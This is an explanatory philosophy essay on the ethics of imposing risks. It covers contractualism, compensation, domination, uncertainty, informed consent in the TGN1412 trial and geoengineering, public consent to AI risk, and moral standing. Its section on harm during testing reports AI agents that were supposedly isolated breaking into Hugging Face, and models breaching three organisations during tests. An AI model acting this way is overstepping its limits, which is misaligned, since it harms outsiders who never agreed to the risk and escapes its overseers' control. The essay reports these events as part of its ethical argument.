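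Imposing a risk on someone is not justified merely because it brings a greater benefit to someone else, since a business's owners could then endanger a family for the sake of their customers. If only a greater benefit to the family counted, almost all traffic would have to stop, because the family gains nothing from a stranger's drive to work. But people can trade risks, as when the family and the stranger each accept the danger from the other's driving.

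People can also trade different kinds of risk. A family living near a factory may never use what it makes, but may buy from a factory in another town, whose neighbours use the first factory's product. Each group of neighbours then bears a risk that benefits the other.

Such a system could still be very unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The owners would have to show why they may expose this particular family, as well as that the factory is worth its risks overall.

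That seems reasonable to ask of them, and it explains why few people object to careful driving. But Hansson calls his proposal preliminary, and much depends on what "equitable" means. It is also unclear who belongs to the system. Mexican cactus growers and cattle holders on Nevis had hardly any risks to trade when the moth arrived.

Judging a whole system could also permit a bad risk. If a country shared its risks fairly overall, the owners might leave out a cheap filter and still say that their factory was part of a system that benefited the family. Hansson could answer that the system would be fairer with the filter. But the family can object to the missing filter without knowing how the country shares its other risks.

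### What can be justified to each person

According to T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism*, an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them together. If we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we should save Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

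Philosophers disagree about how strong a complaint people have when they are put at risk. Suppose one health programme would give a million people a modest benefit but expose each of them to a one in a million chance of dying from it. Another would bring the same benefit but is certain to kill one person, whom the organisers can name.

| | Risk spread over a million people | One named victim |
|---|---|---|
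| **Expected deaths** | 1 | 1 |
| **Strongest complaint beforehand** | A one in a million chance of death | Certain death |
| **Strongest complaint afterwards** | Death, if anybody dies | Death |

Suppose one programme exposes each of many people to a small risk of death, while another will kill one named person, and the expected number of deaths is the same. Someone who only adds up expected deaths would treat the programmes as equally bad. On the *ex ante* view, a person's complaint depends on her prospects beforehand, so the organisers may run the first programme if the benefit is worth so small a risk to each person, but they may not run the second. On the *ex post* view, her complaint depends on what finally happens to her. If somebody dies in the first programme, her complaint is as strong as the named victim's, even though nobody could have named her in advance.

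One expected death doesn't mean that somebody is certain to die, however. The chance of at least one death in the first programme is:

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With ten million people, the chance that at least one is harmed would be about 99.995 per cent. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) gives two tests for when a harm is foreseeable: each of *n* people has roughly a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it, or it is nearly certain that at least one person will. The paper treats these tests as equivalent, but the first programme passes only the first. The second test fits the ex post view better, because that view depends on someone actually having a complaint.

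Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three:

- The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of none.
- The third protects 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified.

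Frick asks what would be best for a single child. In Rüger's version of the calculation, death scores 0, full health 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8:

First vaccine: 8  
Second vaccine: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Every parent who cared only about her own child would choose the second vaccine. If we chose it, we could tell each family, including those whose children died, that we had done what was best for their child. We couldn't say this to the families of the 1,000 identified children if we chose the third vaccine. The ex post view implies that we should choose the first vaccine over either of the others, and so leave a million children with only one working leg, which is very hard to accept.

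Rüger answers with a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. If he shoots at the 25 boxes made of heavy glass, the splinters will slightly disfigure the people inside, leaving each at 9.5. If he shoots at the last box, he will kill the person in it. You have to choose for him. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists will tell you to save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's prospects are then:

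Shooting at the 25 heavy boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52  
Shooting at the last box: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62

On Frick's view, you should let the villain kill the person in the last box. Rüger can't see how covering the glass could make such a difference. The number of minor injuries also matters. If there were 20 heavy boxes instead of 25, the two options would be equal, and if there were fewer than 20, you should save the person in the last box. Contractualists wanted to avoid counting minor injuries to decide whether somebody dies.

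Frick can reply that nobody has added anything up across people, since each hostage would choose the last box for their own sake. This reply is good when it is still open who will suffer, but much less convincing when the victim is already in the box and we just don't know who it is.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes one solution, which is to discount complaints only by the objective chance of harm and not by anyone's ignorance. The person in the last box then has a full complaint, because the shot is certain to kill them. But many ordinary risks may resemble the boxes. If a child's genes determined whether the second vaccine worked, each child's objective chance of dying would already be 0 or 1. The objective view would then count against the second vaccine, as the ex post view does.

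The ex ante view also has trouble when we must choose between helping one person in great danger and many in slight danger. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. This would save two lives on average, but no single miner has as strong a complaint as Jones, so on the ex ante view we should rescue him. We should still rescue him, on this view, if there were 1,000 other miners and we could expect to save 20 of them.

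Frick admits that this goes too far and would let concern for general well-being override contractualism in such cases. Rüger points out that supporters of the ex post view could do the same and reject the vaccine that paralyses a million children because the total loss is too great.

### Paying before or after an accident

The ex post view seems to rule out air travel, because debris from aeroplanes occasionally hits people on the ground. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm this way. He supposes that ten million people live under flight paths and that each has a one in a million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt. Each of those ten has a stronger complaint than a passenger who would have to stay at home if flights were banned.

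Endörfer argues that even on the ex post view people may fly if the victims receive enough compensation. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. One scheme pays this sum to each victim after the accident. Another pays 50 cents to everybody at risk and nothing more to those who are hurt:

10 victims × $500,000 = $5 million  
10 million people × $0.50 = $5 million

Both schemes are worth 50 cents to Jeb beforehand. If the advance payment rose to $1, it would be the better scheme on the ex ante view, and Jeb would get only that dollar for his arm, which Endörfer calls callous.

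A supporter of the ex ante view could say that most people dislike risk and would prefer the larger payment after an accident. Endörfer answers that a slightly bigger payment in advance would change their minds. The supporter could also appeal to a general duty to help the injured. If that duty only requires getting Jeb to a hospital, the ex ante view remains callous. If it requires help worth as much as the $500,000, the ex post view also permits flying, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

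She might add that Jeb could have spent his 50 cents on insurance. This is fair only if someone sells such insurance and Jeb knows about the danger. And no payment can compensate someone the debris kills, so compensation alone can't solve the ex post view's problem with flying.

### Risks that never injure anyone

A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. He aims a revolver with one bullet in it at her head and pulls the trigger, but the chamber is empty, and she never finds out. Nearly everyone would say he has wronged her, though it is hard to explain how.

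One answer is that he harmed the sleeper just by putting her at risk. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls this the *Harm View*. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein, who raised the question in *Is risk a harm?*, separates "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms". On her view, the sleeper has suffered a risk-harm. This harm can't be fear, since the sleeper was asleep throughout.

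Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, argues that talk of risk only reflects our ignorance. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe in a toxin at work fall ill because they have some physical trait. Each man either has the trait or doesn't, and those without it lose nothing. In the same way, the bullet was already in another chamber when the man pulled the trigger. Perry still thinks imposing a risk can infringe someone's rights. In his view, people have a basic interest in not being harmed, and because that interest matters so much, they have a further interest in keeping it secure.

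John Oberdiek holds that risks take away safe options. Somebody who sets a trap on a path leaves other people with one fewer safe path, even if nobody ever walks there. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that in some cases this is only a metaphor. The objection seems right about the sleeper, who could do everything the next morning that she could have done without the risk. But a family living beside a polluting factory may really lose options, such as letting the children play outside.

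The man may have wronged his friend without taking anything from her. Rahul Kumar says that people can object to a drunk driver taking their lives into his hands, even if he misses them. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) connects this with *domination*, being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still dominated, because the master could stop him at any time.

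In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Google's self-driving test cars and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in the test. Maheshwari and Nyholm think she was wronged even though nobody in her family was hurt, because the company could decide how safe her street was and she had no way to contest it.

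On this view, the family beside the factory would still have a complaint if the owners paid generously and fitted a filter without asking, because the owners could remove the filter next year and the family couldn't stop them. The family would need some way to hold the owners to the arrangement, which might involve a right to refuse.

But unchecked power is not always objectionable. A neighbour who makes toast has unsupervised power to burn the family's house down, and hardly anyone would call that domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm write about "serious" risks, so they still need some idea of how large a risk is. Checks on power also don't guarantee safety, since a town that fully controlled its factory could still vote to run it recklessly.

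### Without a probability

Suppose the factory starts to emit a compound that nobody has studied. Chemists can't say how likely it is to make people ill, or what disease it might cause. The owners could no longer apply some of these theories.

| Theory | What the owners need to know | Can they apply it now? |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding up expected harms** | The possible harms and their probabilities | No |
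| **Rights with a limit** | Whether the risk is above the limit | No |
| **Payment in advance** | The expected loss | No |
| **Payment after an injury** | Who was hurt, how badly and by what | Only later |
| **A fair system of risks** | Whether the family gains overall and gets a fair share | Partly |
| **Ex ante contractualism** | Each person's prospects | Only if one option is better on every estimate |
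| **Ex post contractualism** | Whether somebody is nearly certain to suffer serious harm | Only if the answer is clear |
| **Domination** | Who controls the emissions | Yes |

We can partly apply Hansson's rule without knowing any probabilities, because we can still recognize some kinds of unfairness. For example, we can see whether a factory's owners live far from its smoke and keep all the profit.

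A further difficulty for contractualists is that, as Hansson points out, people in an imagined agreement might use different rules for decisions under uncertainty. Someone who follows maximin could reject an option that someone who follows minimax regret would accept. Contractualists would then have to decide which rule is reasonable before they could say what anyone may reasonably reject.

Steigleder designed his theory to work without exact probabilities, by balancing the rights of people on both sides. People may impose a risk if a general ban on risks of that kind would restrict freedom too much, as a ban on careful driving probably would. If generally allowing a kind of risk would endanger people too much, nobody may impose it without a sufficient reason. The new compound seems to belong to this second kind. If every company could emit compounds that nobody had studied, everyone would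 be in danger, while a ban would take away only one of the owners' ways of making money.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a toaster in good condition burns a house down, something unusual must have gone wrong. If the roulette player's revolver had a million chambers and one bullet, the chance of killing his friend might be as small as the chance of a fatal toaster fire, but nothing unusual would have to happen for her to die. This distinction explains why it is permissible to make toast but not to play roulette on someone asleep. It is less useful for the compound, because nobody yet knows what the compound normally does.

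*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk reparable damage on a scale that no one could realistically repair. The owners could find out whether the compound breaks down in soil, and whether they could afford to clean it up, without knowing how likely it is to hurt anyone. If it stays in groundwater for centuries, they have a reason to stop. But this test won't reveal a disease that nobody has thought of.

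### When ignorance is an excuse

Hansson imagines an engineer who lets a very heavy load cross a bridge without reinforcing it, despite a 50 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse. The bridge holds. If only results mattered, she would have acted rightly, which is hard to believe. It makes more sense to judge her by the evidence she had when she decided.

*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* explains that Oberdiek bases risk on the evidence that a reasonable person would use. An engineer who skips a bridge inspection is therefore responsible for what it would have shown her. If risk depended only on the evidence she had, she could avoid blame by never inspecting the bridge.

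Reasonable people can still disagree about which statistics to use. In Perry's toxin example, the risk is a quarter for exposed men overall, but it would be different for a smaller group in which the trait was more common. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that such frequencies have no moral basis and that regulators should stop relying on them. Despite this disagreement, a doctor who could easily check a worker for the trait shouldn't reassure him with the average for all exposed men.

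People who impose a risk often know more about it than the people exposed. In March 2020, according to Maheshwari and Nyholm, office cleaners in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them to clean rooms used by people infected with the coronavirus, without telling them. The cleaners' ignorance didn't make the job more acceptable, because the contractors were accountable for what they themselves knew. By keeping quiet, the contractors also took away the cleaners' chance to refuse.

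How hard someone has to look for a danger depends partly on the cost of looking. Frick considers a vaccine that will fail for certain children, who can be identified only with a very expensive test, and he thinks doctors may give the vaccine without testing. To see how expensive the test might have to be, suppose the vaccine will fail for 1,000 children out of a million, and that any child who tests positive can instead have the vaccine that paralyses a leg.

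| Cost of the test per child | Total cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £1 million | £1,000 |
| £100 | £100 million | £100,000 |
| £10,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |

Skipping the test would clearly be negligent if it cost £1 per child. If it cost £10,000 per child, a health service could probably save far more lives by spending the money on something else, and the families of the children who died couldn't fairly accuse the service of negligence.

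Nobody can calculate whether investigating an unknown danger is worthwhile, because nobody knows what an investigation would find. There can still be good reasons to investigate. The action may be new and its effects hard to contain, a competent person may have warned against it, or a basic check may take little time or money. The duty to investigate is also stronger when other people would suffer the harm.

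All of these applied to the cane toads. Before releasing any toads, the researchers could have offered some to a few captive lizards, so their ignorance of the poison's effects is a poor excuse. The people who released the cactus moth on Nevis had an even weaker excuse, because the moth was known to eat prickly pear and they only had to ask who else in the region grew it. The industrialist of 1800 has a much better excuse, because no reasonable check would have revealed the greenhouse effect.

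Ignorance can also stop being an excuse. The factory's owners may have had no reason to suspect the new compound when they first used it. If the local doctor then starts to see an unusual rash among the neighbours, the owners have a reason to investigate, and they can no longer plead ignorance if they don't.

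## Consent to risks that nobody can fully describe

The factory's owners can't say what their new compound might do. If they asked the family next door for permission to emit it and the family said yes, it would be unclear what the family had agreed to, though many people would think the yes settled the matter. Medical researchers have the same problem whenever they give a new drug to people for the first time.

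*Informed consent* has four elements. The researcher describes the procedure and its risks (disclosure), the volunteer grasps the description (understanding), she is able to make such a decision (capacity), and nobody forces or manipulates her (voluntariness). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this requirement lets one person without medical training overrule many expert physicians.

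Nobody can disclose a danger that nobody has thought of. This also limits a volunteer's understanding, since she may follow every word on the consent form and still not know what could happen to her. Her capacity to consent is unaffected, and her choice can still be voluntary when she signs, but the right to withdraw later gives her little protection once the drug is in her blood.

A researcher can at least disclose that the list of dangers may be incomplete. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, a consent form must describe the risks that researchers can reasonably foresee. Where appropriate, it must also state that the treatment may involve currently unforeseeable risks. But the same statement could appear on the form for a drug that 50,000 people have taken or one that nobody has. A volunteer would learn more from knowing how many people have taken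 the drug, whether it works in a new way, and which tests nobody has done.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated the immune system's T cells. TeGenero, a small German company, hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, the contract research company Parexel gave it to six healthy young men and a placebo to two others. *Ethical Considerations in Phase I studies*, a teaching case, says that the volunteers were to receive £2,000 each and that the dose was 1/500th of the highest dose used in animals.

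Within 90 minutes, all six men who had received the drug were having a *cytokine storm*, in which immune cells release large amounts of signalling chemicals and cause inflammation throughout the body. According to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, all six suffered multiple organ failure. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

The researchers had considered the possibility of this reaction but had not expected it. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter to the ethics committee, on TeGenero's notepaper, which called the risk of a cytokine reaction low but said it could not be "completely excluded". The volunteers' form described cytokine release as "very unlikely", according to *calling for imapartial investigation* (2006), a blog post that reproduces a campaign group's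 statement. The form also compared the danger of a severe allergic reaction to that of eating peanuts or shellfish in a restaurant.

The researchers had listed a cytokine storm as a possible risk, so it was not an unknown unknown. But they badly underestimated its probability, because they didn't know how differently the drug would act in people than in animals.

The government's inquiry, led by Gordon Duff, concluded that the animal studies had met the regulations but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans". *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*, a news report on the inquiry, adds that government scientists later reproduced the reaction in human cells in a laboratory. A safety test on human cells was therefore possible, but a team of 20 needed six months to find the right one. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, says that a mild release of cytokines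 in primates should have made the researchers more cautious. The Royal Statistical Society's experts thought the root cause might be that nobody had properly investigated why the drug seemed to act on only a small subset of T cells when most T cells carry its target.

Duff's group said consent was outside its remit but "extremely important". The ethics committee had already told the researchers that the information sheet was too technical. As far as the Royal Statistical Society could tell, nobody had explicitly told the volunteers that only two of the eight would get a placebo, so they may not have known that each had a 75 per cent chance of receiving the drug.

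Knapp, Raynor and colleagues, in *Performance-based readability testing of participant materials for a phase I trial*, gave the 11-page sheet to ten men of about the volunteers' age and asked them 21 questions about it. For six of the questions, including those about the placebo and the emergency phone number, at least two of the men failed to find and understand the answer. The researchers then rewrote the sheet at about the same length and tested it on 20 more men, all of whom found and understood the answers to 17 questions. The groups were small and not randomized, but the result suggests that clearer writing can improve understanding a good deal. It can't correct a misleading estimate, however, so the volunteers could have understood the words "very unlikely" perfectly and still been misinformed.

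According to BioEdge's *Consent form for drug trial disaster flawed, say critics*, Michael Goodyear, a cancer physician and research ethicist, said that the form left out well-known risks and didn't convey how uncertain a first trial in humans is. The second complaint seems stronger, since the form did name cytokine release. Critics also objected that the company threatened to withhold the £2,000 from anyone who left early, which weakened the volunteers' freedom to withdraw.

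### Agreeing to "whatever may happen"

Suppose the form had said, "This drug may harm you in ways that nobody has thought of, and you accept whatever may happen." It is debatable whether signing it would be consent.

An explorer who joins an expedition into Hansson's jungle knows that it may contain dangers nobody has described. If she goes freely and the leader hides nothing from her, it would be odd to deny that she has accepted those dangers too. If unknown dangers always invalidated consent, nobody could consent to a well-tested drug, because it might have an undiscovered side effect. Forbidding people to volunteer because some dangers are unknown would also overrule their decisions about their own bodies.

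But permission usually has limits. If the drug made a volunteer violent and he attacked his children, it is hard to believe that he agreed to this by signing. He couldn't have weighed the possibility against the £2,000, and he certainly couldn't have accepted it on his children's behalf. A blanket agreement would also reward carelessness, because the less the researchers investigated, the more harms would be excused as unforeseen.

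I think the two sides are partly talking about different things. People can accept a danger without giving up the right to complain about how others handle it. The explorer who accepts the risk of unknown snakes can still object if the leader leaves the medicine chest at home. Similarly, a volunteer can accept whatever danger remains after researchers have taken reasonable care, without accepting harm that a reasonable check would have prevented.

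On one view, a person who joins a trial with unknown dangers agrees partly to a procedure, which she can know about. She can ask who will monitor her, what would make them stop the trial, and who will pay if she is hurt. Bioethicists have a related idea called *broad consent*, in which people agree to a system for governing research rather than to each study. They disagree about whether this is genuine consent.

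The timing of the doses shows why the procedure matters. Parexel began the first infusion at 8 a.m. and the sixth at 9 a.m., and symptoms appeared one to two hours after each man received the drug. By the time the first man was visibly ill, the others had received the drug or were about to. A gap of a few hours would probably have spared most of them, and the reason to wait was clear even without knowing what might go wrong. The information sheet said only that the doses would be staggered "for practical reasons". The volunteers had agreed to try a new drug, but nobody had explained that the schedule would expose all six of them before anyone could see how the first man reacted.

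The Royal Statistical Society recommended that researchers justify the gap between doses and share every aspect of a trial's design with the volunteers, except who gets the placebo. It also wanted them to state risks in numbers and say how uncertain those numbers are. European regulators issued new guidance in 2007. They revised it after a healthy volunteer died in a trial of another drug in Rennes, France, in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*.

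### A veto for everyone

A drug trial can go ahead without a volunteer who refuses to join, but the family can't refuse exposure to the factory's compound without stopping the factory, because everybody nearby breathes the same air.

Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't work for projects that affect whole groups. If everyone affected has a veto, a single refusal stops the project, and at least one person is likely to refuse any large project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as "a society of stalemates", which is the problem of paralysis again. But if the project can go ahead despite refusals, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent, because the people who refused can't opt out.

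He also points out that it is often impossible to say exactly who is affected. Asking for consent focuses attention on whether people will accept a finished proposal, when they might have wanted to help design a different one. The family, for example, might have suggested another compound.

Solar geoengineering is an extreme case because it would change the climate for everybody. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for governing it, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. *Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong, 2016) examines what such consent could mean.

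*Explicit consent* to geoengineering would require asking everyone, including people who don't exist yet. Nobody could disclose all the risks or opt out of the effects, so the consent would be neither fully informed nor voluntary. *Implied consent* infers what people would accept from other choices they have made, as Starr did with accident statistics. Wong objects that this assumes geoengineering is about as risky as something people already tolerate, which nobody can establish when its effects are so uncertain. Inferring consent this way also gives a lot of power to the experts who decide which risks are comparable.

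### Hypothetical agreement and actual votes

*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. He thought they would use maximin. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier imagined a similar choice, but in his version people assume they have an equal chance of being anyone, so they maximise expected value.

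Suppose that geoengineering would benefit 80 per cent of people by 10 each and cost the other 20 per cent 20 each, perhaps by disrupting the rains they depend on. Harsanyi's people would work out the expected value:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 8 − 4 = +4

They would deploy geoengineering. The parties in Rawls's original position would refuse, because the worst position is −20 with it and 0 without it. So one hypothetical agreement permits the project and another forbids it, and no real person has been consulted.

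Wong also questions what imaginary consent adds. If a decision is legitimate because the imagined conditions are fair, their fairness seems to justify the decision without the consent. People with different religions and ideas of a good life may also disagree about which conditions are fair.

A real vote would avoid this problem, but voting ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. If everyone voted in their own interest, 80 per cent would vote for deployment. They would still do so if the minority's loss rose from 20 to 200, although Harsanyi's people would then refuse:

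0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 200 = 8 − 40 = −32

The philosopher David Morrow and his colleagues propose leaving such decisions to legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. These institutions could protect the minority from a ruinous loss or require the kind of fair exchange of risks and benefits that Hansson proposed. But no existing institution represents everyone on Earth in this way, and Wong notes that even a legitimate institution can make an illegitimate decision.

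Wong argues that the choice between these models depends on what kind of democracy people want. People who want citizens to take part in decisions directly will tend to demand explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions. That seems right, but representatives have a practical advantage when dangers are unknown. In a referendum, people approve a proposal as they understand it that day, whereas a standing body can reconsider when somebody discovers a new danger, though this helps only if the project can still be stopped.

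### Who agreed to the risks of AI?

Häggström argues that AI companies are imposing a risk of catastrophe on everyone without democratically legitimate consent. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and asks the family he is driving whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and the family would say no.

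In August 2025, just before OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, Häggström compared the driver with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A powerful AI system could bring far greater benefits than a slightly shorter taxi ride, but it could also kill far more people, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. Unlike the taxi driver, who asked his passengers, Altman hadn't asked the public.

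Häggström accepts Hansson's point about vetoes and doesn't demand that every person agree. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He says nothing like this exists at present.

A company would have a weak case if it replied that people have given implied consent, since they elected governments that allow AI development and hundreds of millions of them use its products. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't accepted a chance of human extinction, and she can't accept it for her neighbour. Häggström also cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries would prefer to slow AI development.

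A better objection is that societies adopted electricity and the internet without the kind of election he describes. If he is right that AI could kill everyone, AI would warrant a stricter standard than those technologies. His argument about consent therefore depends on his view of the danger, which critics dispute. But voters can claim a say in the response without first settling that dispute.

### The Faust parameter

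The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that everyone has a *Faust parameter*, the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. He put his own at 2 per cent. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure for his own parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he believes is above 10 per cent.

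A Faust parameter describes the risk one person would accept, so it doesn't authorise her to impose that risk on others. Suppose five people have parameters of 0, 0.01, 0.5, 2 and 10 per cent. If each has a veto, the group can accept no risk at all. If the majority decides, the group can accept up to 0.5 per cent, because only two of the five would accept more.

The figure is also easy to misuse. Aaronson's 2 per cent was for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns that companies could apply it separately to every release, so that the risks would add up, as they do when a regulator approves AI systems one at a time. If the risks are independent, the combined chance of extinction after *n* releases is 1 − 0.98^*n*:

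| Releases at 2 per cent each | Combined chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 50 | 64% |

To keep the total at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent.

The risks may not be independent. If either every model is dangerous for the same hidden reason or none is, then surviving the early releases is some evidence that later ones are safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. But newer models are also more capable, so an old model's safety may be only weak evidence that its successor is safe.

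### The people who die waiting

Supporters of rapid AI development can also use the argument from consent. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, anyone who delays it is letting people die without their having agreed to the delay.

One answer is that failing to rescue someone is different from endangering them. A company that delays a dangerous system leaves a patient with the disease she already had, but releasing it would expose healthy people to a new threat. This distinction gives less support to a government ban on AI development, because the government would be stopping someone else from attempting a rescue.

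The numbers matter too. Suppose, generously, that AI would prevent half of all deaths, so a year's delay costs 30 million lives. With 8 billion people alive:

30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4%

The delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Whether a year of safety research would achieve that is very uncertain, and a year of waiting without it might not lower the chance at all.

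This calculation leaves out consent. A dying woman may want to take a much bigger risk than her healthy granddaughter, and neither has agreed to let a company choose for both of them. The deaths caused by delay are therefore a good reason to give patients a say, but not to let companies decide alone.

### Harm during testing

Häggström also points out that companies can't test a model before using it, because testing is already a kind of use. Events in July 2026 supported his point. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached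 three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These break-ins harmed outsiders who had not agreed to any risk, whereas the TGN1412 volunteers at least knew they were in an experiment. Hugging Face could investigate and complain afterwards, which nobody could do after an extinction. The break-ins don't show how likely extinction is.

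Governments have taken only small steps towards public control. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An elected president signed it, but it is voluntary, so the public can't hold a company to it. New York's RAISE Act regulates developers of the most advanced models from January 2027. It is closer to what Häggström wants because an elected legislature passed it, but only about one in 400 of the people exposed to the risk live in New York.

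## Risks to those who cannot consent

A family living beside a factory may include a baby, a grandfather with severe dementia and a dog. None of them can agree to breathe a new compound that the factory releases, and nobody can ask the people who will live in the house a century from now. The owners therefore need a substitute for consent, such as a parent's permission or a limit on the risk. They also need to know whom they have to protect. The compound drifts over an oak tree and a river too, and it isn't obvious that polluting a river wrongs the river itself.

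### Who or what anyone can wrong

*Moral standing* means mattering morally for one's own sake. Someone who smashes a vase may wrong its owner but can't wrong the vase. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argues that only beings with interests can have rights, because nobody can benefit or act on behalf of a thing that has no good of its own. Caretakers ought to look after the Taj Mahal for the sake of the people who enjoy it.

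On Feinberg's account, interests consist of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs. Many animals meet this requirement. Neither a dog nor a baby can instruct a lawyer, but a trustee can manage an inheritance for either. Plants have no beliefs, so they have no interests. A tree needs water only in the sense that a car needs oil, and running out doesn't matter to the car. Feinberg accepts that a patient who has permanently lost all awareness has no interests either. Doctors may still have duties concerning this patient, but they owe them to him only if he left instructions beforehand.

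Goodpaster (1978), in *On Being Morally Considerable*, takes a wider view, on which being alive is enough to count morally. A tree grows and heals its own wounds, whereas a car needs oil only because people want to drive it. He also suggests that the capacity to feel pleasure and pain evolved because it helped organisms survive, so it would be odd if feeling mattered and living didn't. That is a weak argument, since the reason a capacity evolved doesn't settle why it matters. Goodpaster separates whether something counts from how much it counts. He needs this distinction, because otherwise releasing the moth to destroy prickly pear would have seriously wronged the plants.

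The legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) that courts let guardians sue on behalf of rivers and forests, with any damages going towards their repair. He answered the objection that nobody knows what a natural object wants by saying that he could tell when his lawn needed water more easily than a government lawyer could tell what "the United States" wanted. New Zealand did something similar in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians.

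Feinberg would reply that a country's interests are really those of its citizens, and a river has no citizens. That seems right, but Stone's proposal can work without answering this objection, because a court can order a company to clean up a river without deciding whether the company wronged the river.

"Imposing a risk on an ecosystem" therefore means different things on these three views. For Feinberg, the people who released the cane toads endangered individual animals and deprived later generations of wildlife, but they couldn't wrong a species, because a species has no desires. For Goodpaster, they also put plants and insects at risk. On both views, benefits may partly offset the harms, since having fewer monitor lizards is good for whatever the lizards eat. Stone's guardian could object to damage to the whole system, but she would have had to persuade a court in 1935 that damage was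 likely, when nobody knew what the toads' poison would do.

### Children and adults who cannot decide

*Proxy consent* is permission that one person gives on behalf of another. The grandfather's daughter might ask what he would have chosen when he was well, an approach lawyers call *substituted judgement*. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of treatment decisions and found that relatives and other proxies predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68 per cent of the time. The baby has never had views on the matter, so her parents have to decide by her *best interests*.

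This standard works well for treatment but badly for research that has no benefit for the child. In the 1970s the theologian Paul Ramsey argued that parents have no authority to volunteer a child for such research. Another theologian, Richard McCormick, replied that parents may do so when the risk is very small, because everyone ought to make small sacrifices for others and the child would agree if she could. Ramsey's objection is strong, since people who ought to help can still refuse. But his rule would have stopped doctors from weighing healthy babies to find out how babies normally grow.

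US rules for research on children largely follow McCormick. A review board, which is a committee that approves studies in advance, places each study in one of four classes:

| Risk to the child | Possible benefit to the child | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Not needed | The usual safeguards |
| **More than minimal** | Yes | The benefit justifies the risk and is at least as good as the alternatives offer |
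| **Slightly more than minimal** | No | The study should yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition |
| **Anything else** | No | Federal approval, after advice from experts and public comment |

Parents must give permission in every class of research, with limited exceptions, and children who are old enough must usually agree. The federal rules have no such scheme for incapacitated adults. A legally authorised representative consents for them, and the board must add safeguards for people who are easy to exploit.

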